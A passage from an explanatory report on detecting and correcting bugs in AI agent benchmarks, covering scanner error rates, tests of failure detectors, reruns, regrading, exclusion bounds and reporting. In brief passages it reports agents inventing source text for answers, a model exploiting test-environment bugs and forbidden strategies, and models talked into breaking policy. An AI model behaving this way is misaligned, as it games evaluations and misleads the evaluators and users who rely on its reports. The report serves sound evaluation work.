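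*UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in conversations with users, marks a score as untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the final verdict. By the same standard, a wrong limit in a script whose output the agent never used should be flagged, but the score needs no correction. The *UserSWE* evaluators read transcripts after each batch and add rules for new kinds of failure, which takes about one person-day per batch.

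### Correcting the count for scanner errors

Kirgis and colleagues had two language models look for flawed tasks among τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and compared the results with the manual review, which found flaws in 25. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and caught 92% of the flawed ones, but only 66% of its flags were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 and caught 96%, with 73% of its flags right. An evaluator who trusted GPT-5's count would have reported that 70% of the tasks were flawed instead of 50%.

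The manual labels are also uncertain. A separate review by Amazon agreed with them on 41 of the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues did their manual check after the models had produced a first set of flags, which may have influenced the check.

A better estimate requires two error rates. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the scanner flags. Specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. If a true share $\pi$ of runs has the bug, the flagged share $q$ combines correct flags and false alarms:

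$$q=\pi\,\mathrm{Se}+(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{Sp}).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{q+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}.$$

Suppose a scanner flags 60 of 300 failed runs, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The estimated true share is

$$\frac{0.20+0.90-1}{0.80+0.90-1}=\frac{0.10}{0.70}\approx 14\%,$$

or about 43 runs. The scanner would flag about 34 of those 43 and also about 26 of the 257 clean runs, which together make 60. So more than two in five flags are false, and the scanner misses about nine real cases. The formula corrects the count but doesn't identify which flags are false.

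The estimate depends heavily on the scanner's specificity. A specificity of 0.90 measured on 100 clean runs has a margin of error of about 0.06. The estimate is 19 runs at a specificity of 0.84 and 63 at 0.96. If the estimate is negative, the scanner flagged fewer runs than its supposed false-alarm rate predicts, so the error rates probably don't apply to these transcripts.

Evaluators who can label some of the 300 runs themselves don't need the formula. Suppose they check 30 of the 60 flagged runs and find 17 real cases, then check 60 of the 240 unflagged runs and find 2. The estimate is

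$$60\times\frac{17}{30}+240\times\frac{2}{60}=42\text{ runs}.$$

The two missed cases represent eight runs, but with so few cases the true number of misses could plausibly be from 2 to about 25. Still, checking only the flagged runs would give no information about misses. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, manual review removed 82 false positives, but reviewers never saw cases below the detection threshold, so the paper's count of silent failures is a conservative estimate.

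The correction is unreliable when the scanner is weak. Rahman and colleagues asked six models whether software-engineering runs contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the faulty runs, and 60.9% of its flags were right. With 306 faulty and 294 correct runs, these figures imply a specificity of about 45%. The correction's denominator is therefore 0.27, so an error of 1 percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by almost 4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but caught only 31.7% of the faulty runs.

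### What tests of detectors show

Zhao and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could recognise a failing run from its first part alone. The model read 2,659 partial transcripts from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. Without knowing the outcomes, it judged whether each run had already passed lock-in, the point after which a run does not recover.

The monitor's warnings were right 82% of the time, but when given only the task's name, it caught only 18.2% of the partial runs that were past lock-in. Also giving it the main requirements raised this to 28.8%. The median warning came at lock-in, and the monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before that point.

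The requirements helped most with errors that look normal without them. Recall rose from 15% to 32% for decisive errors caused by an unchecked assumption, and from 3% to 22% for those caused by ignored requirements. It rose only from 38% to 42% for problems in the environment, which often produce visible errors. A scanner for finished runs should therefore get the requirements too. Its task is probably easier than the monitor's because it also sees the later steps, so these recall figures don't apply to it directly.

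Evaluators can also test a detector by planting faults, but the result may overstate how well the detector works. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) had agents extract values from electronic component datasheets. A formatting option silently blocked one model's tool calls, and the model gave correct values without opening a datasheet and invented the source text. A person discovered this by reading the log.

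Ye and Lin then wrote two rules for attempts with a correct value. One flags an agent that never navigated the datasheet, and the other flags an agent that navigated it but never used the search or table tools. To test the rules, they withheld those tools in 50 runs, and the rules flagged all 50. They call this "recall by construction" because a rule that checks for missing tool calls must flag a run in which the tools were unavailable.

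The same thing would happen to an evaluator who planted `range(1000)` in 50 scripts and searched for `range` with a number. The search would find all 50, but the result wouldn't show how well the detector finds `[:1000]` or a wrong filter. A fairer test uses bugs from real transcripts, planted by someone who hasn't seen the detector's rules.

The rules raised no false alarms on 207 clean attempts, but many of these were repeats of the same 25 extraction tasks. The highest plausible false-alarm rate is 1.4% if all 207 attempts are treated as independent, 4.0% if each combination of task and model is counted once, and about 11% if each task is counted once.

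Ye and Lin also ran 100 attempts in which the tools worked but returned nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. Only eight attempts produced an answer, and all eight were wrong. The rules can't detect these cases because the agent did use its tools. Six of the eight answers correctly reported what the wrong datasheet contained, much as a script can correctly process the wrong file. Searching the right datasheet for the quoted text exposed all 11 runs that had stored a quotation, including some that had declined to answer.

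Rules can also lack a category for what the agent did. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, a calculator returned a corrupted value, and the agent later used a different, often correct number without checking or mentioning the discrepancy. The original rule had no category for such replacements, which made up 10% to 85% of the fault events that could be classified.

### Repairing the suspected cause and rerunning

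If every agent fails a task, the first step is to rerun the reference solution. *ProbeAgent* (2026) did this for nine such tasks, and the grader accepted the reference solution in all nine. The tasks were therefore solvable, but the grader could still have been too strict. In a separate sample of 20 tasks from the same collection, six had a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format.

An evaluator can often test a suspected bug in a script without calling the agent's model again. The evaluator corrects the line, runs the script on the original data and grades the new output. In the example with 1,200 records, correcting the limit changes the output from 50.0 to 55.0, which the grader with a 1% tolerance accepts. If the agent made later decisions based on the wrong number, the evaluator has to restore the state from before the bug, insert the repaired script and let the agent continue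 from there several times.

The repair itself can fail silently. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes changes to a benchmark's inputs that never took effect, so the measured difference was exactly zero. An evaluator whose repair failed this way would conclude that the bug was harmless. To guard against this, the evaluator can check that the repaired script processed 1,200 records before grading the new output.

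When nobody knows where a run went wrong, reruns from intermediate steps can help to locate the point. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for 47 failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. They rebuilt the files and the conversation as they stood after step $t$, let the agent continue many times with its remaining steps, and measured the share of continuations that succeeded. This share estimates $V_t$, the agent's chance of success from that point. The loss at a step is

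$$\Delta_t=V_{t-1}-V_t,$$

and the step with the largest loss is the decisive one. In one run, a file search at step 6 turned the agent towards the wrong part of the code. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and afterwards none of 32 did.

Shen and colleagues first ran eight continuations from points five or ten steps apart, then narrowed down where the largest drops occurred and repeated the measurements there. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, including about 55 to test the labels given by language-model judges.

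Those judges, four models including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. Shen and colleagues tested steps that the judges had labelled, and the agent's chance of success did not fall at 67% of them. The same was true of 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human reader had labelled. Readers tend to mark the step where a wrong idea appears in the code, but in 35 of the 47 runs the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit, often while it was only reading files.

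In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, with no single decisive step. In simulations based on the measured curves, even the full procedure identified the exact step only 28% of the time. The point after which the agent has almost no chance of success is easier to establish, because a long series of failed continuations confirms it.

The method also requires runs that an evaluator can replay exactly. Shen and colleagues could do this for 74% of the runs they tried, and the others printed values that changed each time. The method is also limited to tasks that the agent sometimes solves. If a misreading makes the agent fail every time, $V$ is close to zero from the start and there is no drop to find. In that case, repairing the suspected mistake is more informative than repeating the run.

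An evaluator who already suspects a particular step can skip most of the search and measure $V$ only before and after that step. With 32 continuations on each side, this takes 64 reruns, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.11. This is precise enough to detect a bug that ruins most attempts, but not one that lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points.

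## Correcting and reporting a score that bugs have affected

An evaluator who finds a bug has to decide whether it should change the score. A bug in the task, the environment or the grader makes the score wrong for any purpose, so the evaluator should correct the score. For a bug in the agent's script, the decision depends on what the score is meant to measure.

### Whose bug counts against the agent

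The agent that averaged only the first 1,000 of 1,200 records made an error that should affect its score if the evaluation measures what the model does unaided. A company that gave this agent its sales records would get a wrong average, and a careful analyst would have noticed the missing 200. Someone choosing between agents as they are, or deciding whether to leave one unsupervised, should count the attempt as a failure.

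If the question is what the model could do with modest help, the same attempt may be a spurious failure, because a scaffold that prints row counts might have prevented it. This approach suits tests of dangerous abilities, since a person who wants to misuse a model can also improve the scaffold. It also suits forecasts, because developers may fix a common mistake in the next version.

This second view needs limits, because enough help would fix almost any failure. The fix should work without knowledge of the particular task, and it should not supply the ability being tested. A wrong join on a data-analysis benchmark is a failure of the tested ability, but a wrong path in a helper script may be a spurious failure in a hacking puzzle, which tests whether the agent can find a weakness.

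| Where the bug was | Score for the agent as it is | Estimate of what the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's script | Leave the grade unchanged | Test a general fix and report a second figure |
| Scaffold | Leave the grade unchanged if users get the same scaffold | Repair the scaffold and rerun |
| Task, environment or grader | Correct the score | Correct the score |

Sometimes both the evaluator and the agent contribute to a failure. In Intercode, for example, a file name was wrong, but a more careful agent would have worked around it. Putting such attempts in one row hides the uncertainty, so it is better to have a category for undecided cases.

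*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* sorted 150 recorded failures into 122 genuine failures by the agent, 16 cases of valid work that the grader had rejected, 7 broken tasks and 5 unclear cases. At least 15.3% of the failure verdicts were therefore wrong, or 18.7% if all the unclear ones were wrong too. One broken task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

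Evaluators can't apply the rate of wrong verdicts from one benchmark to another. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, but 5 among 23 on WebArena. It also sampled only failures, so a correction based on it can only raise a score.

### METR's patching exercise with GPT-4o

In 2024, METR tried to estimate how many of GPT-4o's failures modest help could prevent. The model is long out of date, but the method is still useful. The agent attempted 77 tasks ten times each. Trained readers then picked the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR sorted the mistakes into three groups:

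- 68 (45%) showed a real limit of the model.
- 78 (51%) were spurious, meaning that a general change to the scaffold or some further training could probably fix them.
- 6 (4%) needed a fix for the particular task, which might harm performance on other tasks.

This definition of "spurious" is generous, because further training can change a model much more than a better error message does. Faulty code was the main mistake in 15 runs. In 12 others, the agent misread a result, for example by treating a failed script as successful.

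To test one kind of fix, METR then chose 10 failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support, often just before submitting. For each run, METR restored the environment to that point, sampled several possible next actions and took the first one without the mistake. The agent continued from there, and METR repeated the procedure whenever the agent made the mistake again. Four of the 10 runs succeeded. In three of the other six, the agent repeated much the same action until it ran out of tokens.

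So an agent can get past one fixable mistake and still fail because of another, and counting all 78 spurious failures as passes would have been too generous. If 40% of them had become passes, about 31 runs, or 20% of the failures reviewed, would have changed. This estimate is rough because four successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%, and METR took the runs from tasks where it expected spurious failures. METR also reports no comparison group that continued from the same points without the patch, and some of the patched runs might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

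A later study, *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of general help on whole benchmarks by adding a second model to the scaffold. Before any action that would change the environment (roughly one step in six), this model restated the relevant rules and asked the simulated user to confirm. It also removed old material from the conversation history. Qwen3-Thinking's scores rose, in relative terms, by 28% on τ-Bench's airline tasks, 11% on its retail tasks and 7% on SWE-bench Verified.

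This is stronger evidence than patching selected runs, because the help applied to every task and could also have caused new failures. However, a user who confirms each change can catch the agent's mistakes, so some of the gain may come from the user and would be lost if the agent worked alone.

### Regrading, rerunning, excluding and bounding

If an evaluator's bug could not have changed what the agent did, the evaluator only needs to regrade the stored work. This applies to bugs in the grader or the answer key, which the agent never saw. If the bug was in the instructions, the files or a tool, the agent might have acted differently without it, so the evaluator has to run the attempts again.

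Chen replayed the stored tool calls to regrade the 4,320 τ-bench attempts whose database the grader had overwritten. The replay needed no model. New runs could not have reproduced the attempts, because the provider offered no fixed model versions and no way to repeat a model's random choices. To check that the replay was faithful, Chen confirmed that all 33,402 tool outputs matched the stored ones and that the 137 attempts that had never reached the faulty code kept their old database grades. Regrading changed 1,244 attempts from pass to fail and none from fail to pass, which fits this fault.

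When regrading isn't possible, the remaining choices can give quite different scores. Suppose an agent passes 500 of 1,000 attempts, and the evaluator then finds that the instructions for some tasks gave a wrong path. The bug affected 100 of the failures and 50 of the passes.

| Treatment | Passes | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every grade as it is | 500 | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Count all affected failures as passes | 600 | 1,000 | 60.0% |
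| Drop only the affected failures | 500 | 900 | 55.6% |
| Drop all affected attempts | 450 | 850 | 52.9% |
| Rerun all affected attempts, of which 90 now pass | 540 | 1,000 | 54.0% |

The first two rows are bounds. If the affected passes stand, the score without the bug would be between 50% and 60%, whatever would have happened in the 100 failures. If the bug might also have caused passes, the lower bound drops to 45%. Chen describes a general version of this by Gao and Zhou (2026), who sort attempts into those that the stored evidence shows to be passes, those that it shows to be failures, and those that it leaves undecided. With $P$ supported passes and $U$ undecided attempts out of $N$, the score lies in the range

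$$\left[\frac{P}{N},\ \frac{P+U}{N}\right].$$

Treating all 150 affected attempts as undecided gives $P=450$ and $U=150$, and so a range of 45% to 60%.

Dropping only the affected failures biases the score upwards, because it removes attempts based on their result. Suppose the wrong path was harmless and every agent ignored it. The true score is then 50%, but dropping the 100 failures gives 55.6%. If the bug had touched 300 failures, dropping them would have given 71.4%. An evaluator could raise any agent's score this way by finding more harmless bugs in its failed runs.

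Dropping all 150 affected attempts avoids this bias, but it assumes that, without the bug, they would have passed as often as the other 850. In the example, they passed 33% of the time and the others 53%. The bug may have caused the difference, or the affected tasks may have been harder, in which case 52.9% is the score on an easier test.

Rerunning can bias the score in a similar way. If the evaluator reruns only the 100 affected failures, the agent gets a second chance at tasks it failed and keeps its passes. If 30 of those reruns succeed only because the model's output varies, the score rises to 53% even if the bug had no effect. The evaluator therefore has to rerun the 50 affected passes too. For the same reason, the evaluator should identify affected attempts by something other than the outcome, such as whether the task's instructions contained the wrong path.

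Some faults, such as a lost connection, can only produce failures. Excluding the affected attempts is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the agent. In the GPT-4o tests, METR removed runs that had stopped for such reasons. These were fewer than 3% of the total, so counting them as failures instead could hardly have changed the results. If the share were larger, excluding them could favour agents whose long runs are more likely to lose the connection.

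Excluding attempts also causes problems for pass^k. If a dropped connection ruins one of five attempts at a task, the remaining four are too few to estimate pass^5. The evaluator has to run another attempt or leave out the whole task.

The choice of treatment can greatly change a result, as it did when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. When METR counted those attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, the 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as passes, the horizon was over 270 hours. When it excluded them, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

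The middle figure is the least certain of the three, because dropping the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The case also shows the limits of asking whose bug it was, since the faults were in METR's environment but the agent exploited them.

### The re-analysis of τ-Bench's airline tasks

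Kirgis and colleagues corrected a benchmark by exclusion. They used results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which all ran with the same simple scaffold on the 50 airline tasks of τ-Bench. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy.

Kirgis and colleagues wrote a rubric from the tasks whose pass rates looked suspicious. Two language models then read failed runs together with the policy and the answer key. They marked a run as the benchmark's fault only if the agent had followed the policy, had reasonably done what the customer asked, and had most likely failed because of one of these faults:

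- The answer key contradicted the written policy.
- The answer key contradicted what the database or a tool returned.
- The customer's instructions allowed several readings, and the answer key accepted only one.

Kirgis and colleagues then checked every task by hand, which gave the 25 flawed tasks:

| Kind of flaw | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the policy | 9 | The expected actions include a cancellation that the policy forbids |
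| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The customer does not name the payment method or the reservation to cancel |
| Database or grading error | 8 | A tool for upgrading the cabin changes only the price; the grader rejects correct actions because of a data-type error |

The researchers removed all attempts at the 25 flawed tasks, including passes, and recalculated pass^5 on the rest, without repairing the tasks or rerunning any attempts. The average over the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The paper describes the original average as an underestimate of nearly 50%, which is correct relative to the new figure. The increase is 19.2 percentage points, or 92% of the old figure.

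These averages also show how agents did on the removed tasks. A pass^5 of 20.8% on 50 tasks means that agents solved an average of 10.4 tasks in all five attempts, and 40.0% on the remaining 25 means that they solved 10. They therefore solved an average of only 0.4 of the 25 flawed tasks in all five attempts. The score nearly doubled because excluding the flawed tasks halved the number of tasks but removed almost no successes.

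This is strong evidence that the old score was too low as a measure of ability, but it doesn't establish 40% as the right score for the full set. If someone repaired the 25 tasks, pass^5 could be anywhere from 20%, if the agents still failed them all, to 70%, if they solved them all reliably. Using 40% for the full set means assuming that the repaired tasks would be about as hard as the others.

The rubric also skipped every run that had passed, so it could not find tasks that accept wrong work. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. An agent that does nothing might still pass some of these, so 40% could be too high even for the tasks that remain.

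The logs of those 13 tasks also showed that customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two models had roughly equal pass^5 scores.

Cuadron and colleagues had already audited the same benchmark at Amazon, and they repaired the tasks instead of removing them, so the benchmark still covers the same situations. In one retail task, the answer key required exchanging an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, it required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the policy allows that only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer did not want to do. Regrading the existing runs may be enough when only an answer key is corrected, but changing the customer's instructions would change the conversation and therefore requires new runs.

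The two audits flagged 25 and 24 tasks, of which 20 were the same. Excluding every task that either audit flagged would leave a "clean" subset of 21 tasks instead of 25 or 26. Anyone who reports a score on a clean subset should therefore say which tasks it includes. Princeton University bases its main results on its 26-task subset but still lists the full set, with a warning on that version's *Benchmark* page. Sierra instead repaired tasks for τ³-Bench and took many of the corrections from outside audits, especially Amazon's.

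### Why every compared model needs the same correction

A repaired evaluation is a different test, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Suppose two models would each pass 60% of attempts on the repaired version, and the bug had lowered each score by 5 percentage points. If the evaluator reruns only the first model, the scores are 60% and 55%, and the whole gap comes from the repair.

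Subtracting the same amount from every model's score is not an adequate correction, because bugs rarely affect all models equally. Chen's correction lowered the average score by 28.8 points. Subtracting 28.8 points from each agent's score would have left DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first with 69.2%, just ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus with 68.9%. Regrading instead put Qwen3.7-Plus ahead, with 73.1% to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 64.4%.

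Rerunning everything is often impossible. When it moved to its Time Horizon 1.1 task set and new evaluation software, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had older results. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed large changes to the scaffold. When models can't be rerun, the evaluator can list their old scores separately under the old version number. Running a few of the still-available models on both versions also shows how much the change affects their scores, though not how much it would have affected those of the missing models.

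If a bug affects only certain tasks, rerunning those tasks for every model is usually enough. But a provider may have changed a model since the first run. Rerunning some unaffected tasks as well would show whether their scores have changed. If they have, the evaluator should rerun everything.

Even a correct repair may not settle the ranking. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, used stricter tests to recheck the passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passes, with a range across agents of 10.8% to 23.2%. Before the correction, the data could not separate the leader from 22 other agents. Afterwards, the leading group still had five members.

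The correction reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of agents that were next to each other in the ranking and not exactly tied, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. Dong and colleagues conclude that the order within such pairs was already noise before the correction, and they recommend reporting groups of agents that the data can't separate instead of exact ranks. Their recheck covered only passes, so it could only lower scores. Nobody has released data on each agent's wrongly rejected patches.

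### What to report

Readers can judge a corrected score only if they know which test produced it. Dong and colleagues looked at 57 model cards (the documents developers publish with a new model) for flagship models from seven laboratories. Only about a third of the agent results in a card were comparable with those for the laboratory's previous flagship, meaning both used the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and harness.

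A report should state at least the following:

- **Harness version.** This includes the versions of the tasks, environment, grader and scaffold, and the model's exact name, provider and test dates.
- **Attempts per task.** The report should give the number planned, completed and excluded, with the reason for each exclusion. Uncertainty estimates should treat attempts at the same task as related, because ten attempts at one task carry less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks.
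- **Share reviewed.** Passes and failures need separate figures, along with how the reviewers chose the transcripts and whether people or language models read them.
- **Bugs found.** For each bug, readers need to know where it was, how many passes and failures it touched, and what the evaluator did about it. Bugs in the agent's scripts belong in a separate list, because they normally leave the score unchanged.
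- **Scores before and after correction.** Both scores should appear for every compared model. The report should also say whether a change is in points or relative, which is unclear for the HCAST bug.

For the example with the wrong path, a short report could read as follows. The details beyond the worked example are invented.

> The agent passed 54.0% of attempts on harness version 1.5, compared with 50.0% on version 1.4. We ran 100 tasks ten times each and excluded no attempts. Two people read 50 passes and 50 failures chosen at random, and a program searched all 1,000 transcripts. The instructions for 15 tasks named a wrong path, which affected 100 failures and 50 passes. We corrected the path and reran all 150 attempts, for this agent and the two we compare it with. In the random sample, a silent bug in the agent's own script had changed the answer in 9 failures and 2 passes, and we left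 those grades unchanged.

The last two sentences help readers with different questions. Someone who wants to use the agent as it is can rely on the 54.0% score, while a developer can see that silent bugs changed the answer in 9 of 50 failures. The report doesn't claim that fixing those bugs would produce passes, because nobody has rerun the failures. The two passes may mean the grader is too lenient, so an evaluator should look at them before publishing the score.

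Releasing the old and new grades for each attempt, as Chen did, lets others check the correction or apply a different one. Kirgis and colleagues also propose a public register of known faults for each benchmark. Evaluators now publish these faults in scattered papers, blog posts and social media threads, where the next user of the benchmark can easily miss them.
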